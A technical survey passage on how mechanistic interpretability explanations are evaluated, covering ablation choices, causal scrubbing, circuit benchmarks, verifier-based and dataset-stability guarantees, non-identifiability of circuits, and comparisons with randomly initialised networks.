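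Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging across prompts before dividing the circuit's result by the model's gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores when they divided first.

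An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Some of the IOI prompts had scores above 10,000%, presumably because the intact model barely preferred either name and the denominator was close to zero. Scores on more typical prompts also varied widely. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit and its model disagree most. It found that the IOI circuit, and another for completing the documentation of Python functions, behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary examples of the task. Certified circuits, which come with guarantees over a range of inputs, are one response to this problem.

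The choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct, even when researchers know the algorithm. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Their program computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the compiled model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy from another input.

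An earlier evaluation ran three circuit discovery algorithms with resample ablation or approximations to it, but scored their results against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for resample ablation and ran all three on edges, each recovered that circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that behavior for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

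Some recent studies test a larger circuit than the one they report. A discovery algorithm may select only a few of a head's outgoing connections, but the evaluation leaves all of them intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Leaving all the connections intact raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. The stricter test also showed that different circuits could perform the same task, so a good score does not identify a unique circuit.

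The measured overlap between two circuits can also depend on how their components are selected. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule selected the ten highest-scoring heads. But several heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

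### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests where a computation happens. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a more demanding procedure that also tests claims about what each part computes. The researcher states a hypothesis as a graph of the model's computation, a simpler interpretation graph, and a map from the nodes of the interpretation to those of the model. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps all of them at random and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

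Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher proposes that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis treats the third number and another component, C, as irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, so D should answer "yes".
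2. Pick a random input for which D should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A should answer "yes" and B "no".
3. Compute A's activation from another random input whose first number exceeds 3. Compute B's from a separate input whose second number does not. Even within A, replace the second and third numbers, since the hypothesis treats them as irrelevant to it.
4. Compute C's activation from any input at all.
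5. Combine these activations, record the output, and repeat the process many times.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Redwood Research chose resampling because the hypothesis is only that component C carries no information relevant to the task, which doesn't imply that the model could work without C. Replacing C's activations with those from another input keeps them in their usual range but breaks their connection with the current input.

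Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A score of 100% meant the scrubbed model performed as well as the intact one, and 0% was the score for randomly shuffled labels. The researchers had identified three important heads, two that check the number of opening and closing parentheses and one that checks their nesting. The hypothesis scored 88% when it also specified how the model performs the counting check, 84% when it specified the nesting check instead, and 72% when it specified both. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, and the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

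They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score of "B". The simplest version of this account recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. A version that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and let information flow through some additional paths recovered 86%.

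Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis that leaves out information the model needs, as long as the dataset contains swaps that expose the omission. It can also reject circuits that pass easier tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits from models trained with most of their weights set to zero. These circuits did well under mean ablation but were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

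The procedure can miss several kinds of error. If the prompts that mention Paris are exactly the ones that mention France, it cannot distinguish a Paris detector from a France detector. It checks only which inputs a component treats alike, so it also cannot distinguish a component that signals "greater than 3" from one that signals "not greater than 3". If no two inputs in the dataset share the property in question, the procedure has nothing to swap and cannot detect an error.

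Scrubbing can even raise the score of a false hypothesis. Some components suppress a heuristic that sometimes fails, which hurts performance on prompts where the heuristic works. If a hypothesis leaves these components out, scrubbing scrambles their activations, which improves performance on those prompts and can hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

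A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote of the scores in a comment, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". An explanation that scores 50% might be mostly correct with minor omissions, or basically wrong. In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure available, but said that the poor results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that the method had worked decently on very small models and that the published explanation of clock arithmetic had held up well.

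### Benchmarks and planted circuits

Since so many choices affect a score, researchers can compare discovery methods fairly only if they fix those choices in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, did this for four tasks and four language models, including IOI in GPT-2 small. Their benchmark resamples activations from specified counterfactual prompts and uses the normalised score *f*. Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, which prevents it from winning through a lucky choice of cutoff. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a fraction *k* of the model's connections, the two summary scores are

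$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits depart from the model in either direction, so zero is best. The two scores can rank circuits very differently. A method whose circuits all matched the model exactly would have a CPR of 1, but the best GPT-2 small entry for IOI in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark scored 2.43, which means its circuits were, on average, more than twice as decisive as the model they came from. CMD is more relevant for judging an explanation.

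The best methods in the original benchmark estimate the effect of patching every connection from gradients, which is much faster than patching each one in turn. On IOI in GPT-2 small they had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But the score depended on the ablation used to find the circuit. One of these methods scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, because their evaluation also uses counterfactual activations. The benchmark therefore shows which methods do best under one kind of ablation, but doesn't test whether that kind is right for a given question.

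*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the results of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. IOI left little room for improvement, and the best CMD for GPT-2 small fell from 0.03 among the gradient-based methods to 0.02. Scores on harder multiple-choice science questions were much worse.

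Checking whether a method has found the right circuit requires a model whose circuit is already known, so none of these scores is enough. Tracr provides such models, but their weights don't resemble those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic ones, made by training transformers to carry out a planted algorithm. The training objective favors networks in which swapping internal activations has the same effect as swapping the matching variables in the algorithm (an interchange intervention). The training also stops components outside the planted circuit from affecting the output.

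Mueller and colleagues used this approach to plant an IOI circuit and then checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, the best method reached 0.81, and random guessing scored 0.44. Patching every connection individually, which measures each effect exactly, scored only 0.28, even though it had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two results come from different models, but they are a reason not to assume that a method with good faithfulness scores also finds the true circuit.

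*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Planted circuits are an imperfect substitute because the training procedure prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so they cannot act as backups for it. Such backups are one of the main difficulties in testing ordinary models. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup name movers compensated for almost all of the lost effect when the name movers were removed.

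## Guarantees over a whole range of inputs

Ablation scores and causal scrubbing both rely on a sample of inputs, and an explanation that matches a model on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next one. If the thousand inputs are drawn independently from some distribution and the explanation matches the model on all of them, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%. This bound still allows rare failures, and it does not cover inputs from elsewhere or inputs that someone has picked to cause a failure.

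Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and bound the original model's average prediction loss, $R(M)$, by

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the average loss when the model runs on reconstructions built from a fixed pool of features, $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the three unknown terms from held-out text and add a margin for sampling error. Their bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B are informative only in the sense that they are better than guessing uniformly among all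 tokens. The guarantee concerns average loss, so individual inputs can still have high loss, and it does not establish whether the features are meaningful.

### How a verifier bounds a network

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a specified set, even an infinite one. Researchers obtain such guarantees from neural-network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's outputs have some property for every input in the set. (Compact proofs also give worst-case bounds, but they use a mechanistic explanation to shorten the proof.)

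One verification method, reachability analysis, pushes the whole set through the network layer by layer. The set usually starts as a box, in which each entry of the input vector can vary within an interval. The verifier stores it as a zonotope, which consists of a centre *c* and adjustable multiples of some fixed vectors $g_i$:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

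Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix gives exactly another zonotope. Applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU generally does not, so the verifier replaces the function with a straight line plus an interval wide enough to contain the error. The final set contains every output the network can produce, so any bound on the set also holds for the network. This property is called soundness.

The final set usually also contains impossible outputs, which makes the bound loose. Suppose a neuron and its replacement both compute ReLU(*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, so their difference is always zero. The verifier writes each as 0.5*x* plus an error between 0 and 0.5. When it subtracts one from the other, the 0.5*x* terms cancel. But it treats the two errors as independent, so it can prove only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

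A verifier could get the exact answer by handling negative and positive *x* separately, because ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. But the number of cases can double with each added neuron. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore accept looser bounds for large networks.

### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff applied reachability analysis to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They first tested whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence changes but its meaning does not. They collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia text, chose a word with several senses in each, and paraphrased the text before it in three ways:

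- *Minor*: replace one content word with a synonym.
- *Medium*: replace every content word with a synonym.
- *Major*: have a language model rephrase the sentence while keeping the chosen word.

For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the chosen word under all the paraphrases and took the smallest box that contained them. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

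| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major | Major, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
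| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The figures are averages across layers, except in the last column. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, about 11 of the 20 features on average survived a minor paraphrase and about 5 survived a major one. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its sparse autoencoder, but for Gemma 2 2B the sparse autoencoder was more stable.

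The true minimum overlap may be lower, because a search can miss the worst point. But a point in the box can combine entries from different paraphrases, so it may not correspond to any real sentence. The table is better evidence of how sensitive the features are near a group of paraphrases than of how often ordinary rewording changes them.

### Delta-equivalence

High overlap would not establish faithfulness either. A replacement network that activated the same features for every input would have perfect overlap and explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement network to stay close to the model. A sparse autoencoder at layer *k* is *δ-equivalent* to the model over a set $\mathcal{H}_k$ of activation vectors if

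$$\| h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h) \|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k.$$

For a transcoder, the condition is $\| \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h) \|_\infty \le \delta$, where the left side is the largest error in any single entry of the output vector. A smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee, but Ladner and Althoff do not specify how small it must be for the replacement network to count as faithful.

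To find the smallest δ they can prove, they build a network that outputs the difference and query the verifier repeatedly, lowering δ after each success and raising it after each failure. This gives an upper bound on the worst error, and searching for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound. The gap between the bounds can be wide. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.06 and 0.23 under minor paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.94 under major ones.

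At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove that the sparse autoencoder's error was below 1. Ladner and Althoff observed changes of similar size in GPT-2's own residual stream over the same kinds of input. The errors grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still allow a meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds cannot fully explain this trend, because the lower bounds rose too. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders, as expected, because they must approximate an MLP's output rather than reconstruct their own input.

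Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 sparse autoencoder of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the verified error set. The proven bound fell by about 90%, but its median was still about 50. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and the retrained autoencoder reconstructed ordinary inputs slightly less well. In a separate test with a box that let each entry move by only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

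Retraining did little to stabilise the features. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible activation. Only 2 or 3 of the original 20 met this criterion. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, because its next-token prediction changed on 21% of minor paraphrases. If a model reacts differently to a synonym, a faithful explanation should change as well. But loose bounds could also produce a low count, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

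These guarantees hold one layer at a time, over boxes that Ladner and Althoff built from sampled paraphrases. A paraphrase outside the sample may fall outside the box. Propagating a set of sentences from the first layer would avoid this problem, but the bounds often become too loose to be useful. One could also combine the separate guarantees by showing that each layer's output set fits inside the next layer's box, but at layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small.

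Even a proof with δ equal to zero would show only that the sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations, which it might do with features that the model does not use. Ladner and Althoff add that a replacement network may lack a feature for something the model represents, so a researcher reading the network's features would miss it.

### Circuits that come with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits in small image models, and define two guarantees for those circuits. A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance of the full model's output for every image in a continuous region, with the components outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. It is *patching-robust* if its output on a given image stays within the tolerance whichever activations the outside components take, out of all those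 that images in a region can produce. To check either condition, Hadad and colleagues connect a copy of the model to a copy of the circuit and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs.

The basic search starts with the full network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. A comparison search followed the same steps but checked agreement only on three sample images instead of requiring a proof. The verifier then tested how many of the resulting circuits were input-robust.

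| Task | Components in the model | Average size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

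All the certified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which took less than a second to find. But the sampled search used only three images, which is a weak test, so it might have done better with more.

The certified regions were also very small. For handwritten digits, each pixel value could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the proof covered more images, but the average certified circuit grew to 29 of the 34 neurons and was hardly simpler than the network.

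Patching robustness has a related weakness. When the region contains only images nearly identical to the original, the components outside the circuit still receive most of the original information, so the test is much milder than copying activations from an unrelated input. In one run that required both kinds of robustness, the procedure returned an empty circuit that met the conditions. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case from their results, but it shows that a valid certificate can establish little when the region and tolerance are badly chosen.

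### What "minimal" guarantees

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Component $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and because the duplicates cancel, its output is always $x_2$.

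| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components ($v_1$ is needed, $v_6$ is not) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

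Every circuit in the table gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. The subset-minimal circuit and the cardinally minimal one share no components and compute the answer differently. Proving that both circuits are always correct, and that neither has a superfluous part, therefore does not show which one describes the network's method.

The one-pass search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and any activations that different parts of the network can produce separately can also occur together. The last condition is hard to meet because activations taken from two images usually do not combine into a state that a single image could produce.

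Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Under the same condition, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each *blocking set*, a group of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is therefore a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets of up to three components in the digit network to get a lower bound on circuit size. Some of the circuits they had found matched this bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed. Even for 34 neurons, this took thousands of verifier queries per image.

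### Stability when the dataset changes

A researcher who uses slightly different examples may find a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this instability. Their method works with any circuit discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
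4. Include a component if the counts show, with high confidence, that it appears in more than a share *τ* of such runs. Exclude it if it is absent from more than *τ*. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

Suppose someone then inserts, deletes or replaces *r* examples in total. The change can affect a run only if at least one of those examples survives the random deletion, which has probability $1 - p^r$. A component that appeared in more than *τ* of the runs therefore keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. Solving for *r* gives the number of edits that the certificate covers:

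$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

Anani and colleagues prove that the majority cannot change. This is slightly weaker than their stated claim that the certified decision cannot change. A component's share could still drop below *τ*, in which case the method would abstain and the component would leave the circuit.

This approach scales much better than a verifier because it only has to rerun the discovery algorithm. Anani and colleagues applied it to ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate components, and to GPT-2 Small, with 32,491 candidate connections. For ResNet-101, they reused intermediate results, and the whole procedure took 2.4 times as long as a single search. The main certificates for image models covered one edit. For the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the certificate covered nine edits, and the certified circuit answered every test prompt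 correctly with 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the uncertified circuit.

On other language tasks, the certificates covered between 42 and 59 edits, but this required deleting each example with probability 99%. The datasets had 100 prompts, so runs used one prompt on average, and more than a third would have had none. The certificates cover this many edits largely because each run depends on very little of the data.

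The certified image circuits were also smaller and more accurate than uncertified ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the uncertified circuits and 78% for the full model. However, Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full model scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Such circuits may be useful for classification, but a circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not faithfully describe the model's behaviour.

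Stability also does not imply correctness. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same ten components would be stable under any number of edits. A more realistic problem is consistent bias in the dataset. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, the certified circuit may include water detectors, and replacing one photograph will not remove them. Anani and colleagues caution that their guarantees are relative to the chosen dataset and the kind of edit. The vote also cannot correct a mistake that the discovery algorithm makes on every run.

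## When many explanations pass the same test

Even a circuit that comes with a proof may have rivals. In the six-component network that Hadad and colleagues constructed, two circuits with no components in common both gave the right output for every input, and neither had a part to spare. The property that such cases lack is *identifiability*, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data:

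$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Without this property, collecting more data doesn't help. Someone who observes only the sum of two unknown quantities can measure that sum as precisely as they like and still not know whether the quantities are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mechanistic explanations. Explanations are identifiable under a set of criteria if only one explanation of a given behaviour can meet them. Two explanations are *incompatible* if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail do not count as incompatible, just as a program's source code does not contradict its machine code. Researchers often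 write about "the circuit" for a task, which suggests that they expect only one.

### Enumerating the explanations of a small network

To test this expectation, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They searched it in two ways, corresponding to the field's two main strategies.

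The first strategy, *where-then-what*, looks for a circuit and then interprets it:

1. List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and keep those that make no mistakes.
3. Go through the neurons of each remaining circuit, layer by layer. For each neuron, look for a threshold that splits its activations into 0 and 1, and for a logic gate that produces this split from the values of the preceding neurons.
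4. If several gates fit, follow each one as a separate interpretation. If none fits, abandon that interpretation.

There were 85 circuits that made no mistakes, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy, *what-then-where*, starts from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that could carry its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate mapping with interchange interventions, which swap activations between two runs and make the matching swap in the algorithm. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to test. They tried only two algorithms, and both had mappings that passed every test. After they excluded mappings contained in larger ones, 159 remained.

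### Two explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. The table below compares two of them, because the numbers alone do not show how much the explanations conflict. A and B are the inputs, P and Q are neurons in the first hidden layer, and R and S are neurons in the second.

| Neuron | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
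| P | 0 only if A and B are both 1 (NAND) | 1 only if A and B are both 0 (NOR) |
| Q | 1 only if A and B are both 0 (NOR) | 0 only if A and B are both 1 (NAND) |
| R | 0 only if P is 1 and Q is 0 | 0 only if Q is 1 and P is 0 |
| S | P or Q | P or Q |
| Output | Not R | Not R |

Both explanations give the right output for all four inputs, yet they swap the roles of P and Q. This is possible because P's activation has three levels: above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one of them is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. A logic gate has only two levels, so P looks like NAND to a researcher who puts the threshold at −0.003 and like NOR to one who puts it at 0.321. The same is true of Q. It would arguably be better to describe both neurons as counting the ones in the input, but the search did not allow variables with three values.

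The two explanations also make different predictions about an intervention. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) and copies in P's activation from a run on (0, 1). Under Explanation 1, P stands for 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. Under Explanation 2, P changes from 1 to 0, and the output should become 1. At most one of these predictions can be right, so the explanations are incompatible, and this experiment would rule out at least one of them.

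Many of the other differences are trivial. NOR can only be 1 when NAND is 1, so one combination of P and Q never occurs, and many of the 24 interpretations differ only in what a gate would do with that combination. Only six of them disagree about the value of some neuron on an actual input. The second strategy has a similar problem. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tried on this network, four had perfect mappings. Two of the four are

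$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big),$$

where ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". These formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means "true" or "false". The totals in the tens of thousands therefore greatly exaggerate the number of distinct algorithms, but six substantially different interpretations of a single circuit are still too many for the criteria to be identifiable.

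### How the number changes with size and training

The counts increase quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Across that range, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped any circuit that included more than about 70% of the network.

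Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When a network of fixed size learned several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added gate up to four, with no clear change after that. A likely reason is that learning more tasks leaves fewer spare neurons. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more components, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

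Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the full network has any valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

### Rival circuits or variants of one mechanism

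Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a discovery algorithm repeatedly and compare the results. Makou and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on a simple copying task. The prompt contains a random series of words, some unrelated words and then the beginning of the series again, and the model has to supply the next word. They extracted three circuits for each combination of five models and five sets of words, which gave 75 circuits. Four of the sets differed in how common the words were in the training text, and the fifth was mixed.

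The circuits for rare and common words differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated extractions with words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges. The difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits is therefore weak evidence that the models copy these words by different methods.

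Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections that appeared for only one set of words were specialised for those words. They started with the connections common to all five sets, added the ones specific to a single set, and measured accuracy on every set. The average gain on the other sets was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the connections' own set, whereas specialised connections should mainly help with their own words. The set-specific connections achieved nothing in isolation, while connections that appeared for most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function *phantom specialization*.

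These circuits are better understood as variants of one explanation than as rivals. The copying mechanism, in which heads that attend to the previous token pass information to induction heads, lies almost entirely within the common core. Outside that core, the models seem to have many redundant connections, and small differences in the data can change which ones the discovery algorithm keeps. The disagreement over P and Q is more serious because it concerns what a neuron represents.

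The tests could detect real specialisation. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and in six of these models the same tests found both structural and functional differences. However, the Pythia experiments did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component. They also did not test whether a single circuit has several algorithmic interpretations, which accounted for most of the ambiguity in the XOR network.

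### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method whose criteria are too permissive may also find explanations in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they used a trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

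They labelled the features automatically and scored the labels with a common procedure. A language model receives texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit a feature's label. Features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance.

The features themselves were not equally interesting. In one of the randomised 6.9-billion-parameter models, a feature responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small". Features like these are easy to label, so they score well. Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each feature responds with the entropy

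$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it generally stayed low. High entropy is not enough by itself, since the control had the highest entropy and its features were meaningless. But only trained models had features that combined high entropy with good labels, so the two measures together are more informative than either alone.

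Random networks may yield interpretable features because the text already has a suitable structure. Suppose a token's vector is approximately *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and *D* contains the features' directions. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into *WDz*, which contains the same features in new directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more. They conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders find anything extra in trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

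Other methods have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Methods based on causal abstraction can also align algorithms with untrained language models.

### Testing findings against explicit alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher chooses a statistic *T*, such as the faithfulness of a circuit, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on *B* networks that lack the mechanism in question and calculates

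$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Here $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network, $T_b$ is the result for comparison network *b*, and # counts the comparison networks that do at least as well as the trained one. A small value means that comparison networks rarely match the trained network. Twenty comparison networks are enough to reach a value below 0.05.

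The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But the test could not distinguish any layer from the corresponding layer of 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than random ones. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a series of random layers.

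In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. Without the comparison to random layers, a researcher might have credited the trained layers with all the geographical information.

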